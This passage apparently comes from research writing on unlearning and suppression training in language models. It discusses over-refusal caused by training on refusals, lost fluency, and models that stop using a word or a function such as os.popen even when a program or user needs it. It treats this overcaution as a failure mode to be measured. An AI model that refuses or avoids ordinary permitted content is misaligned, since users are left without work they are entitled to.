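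Over-refusal instead comes mainly from training on refusals, which needs no penalty. Such training can also damage fluency, as JensUn's poor general writing on TOFU shows. The nearest equivalent in token-level training is a model that avoids a word even when the user needs it. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* warns that a model may stop using a function such as os.popen, which runs system commands, in programs that require it. Paech and colleagues tested for this by asking models to use a banned phrase exactly three times in a story, and report that their methods still allowed the phrase when the prompt called for it.
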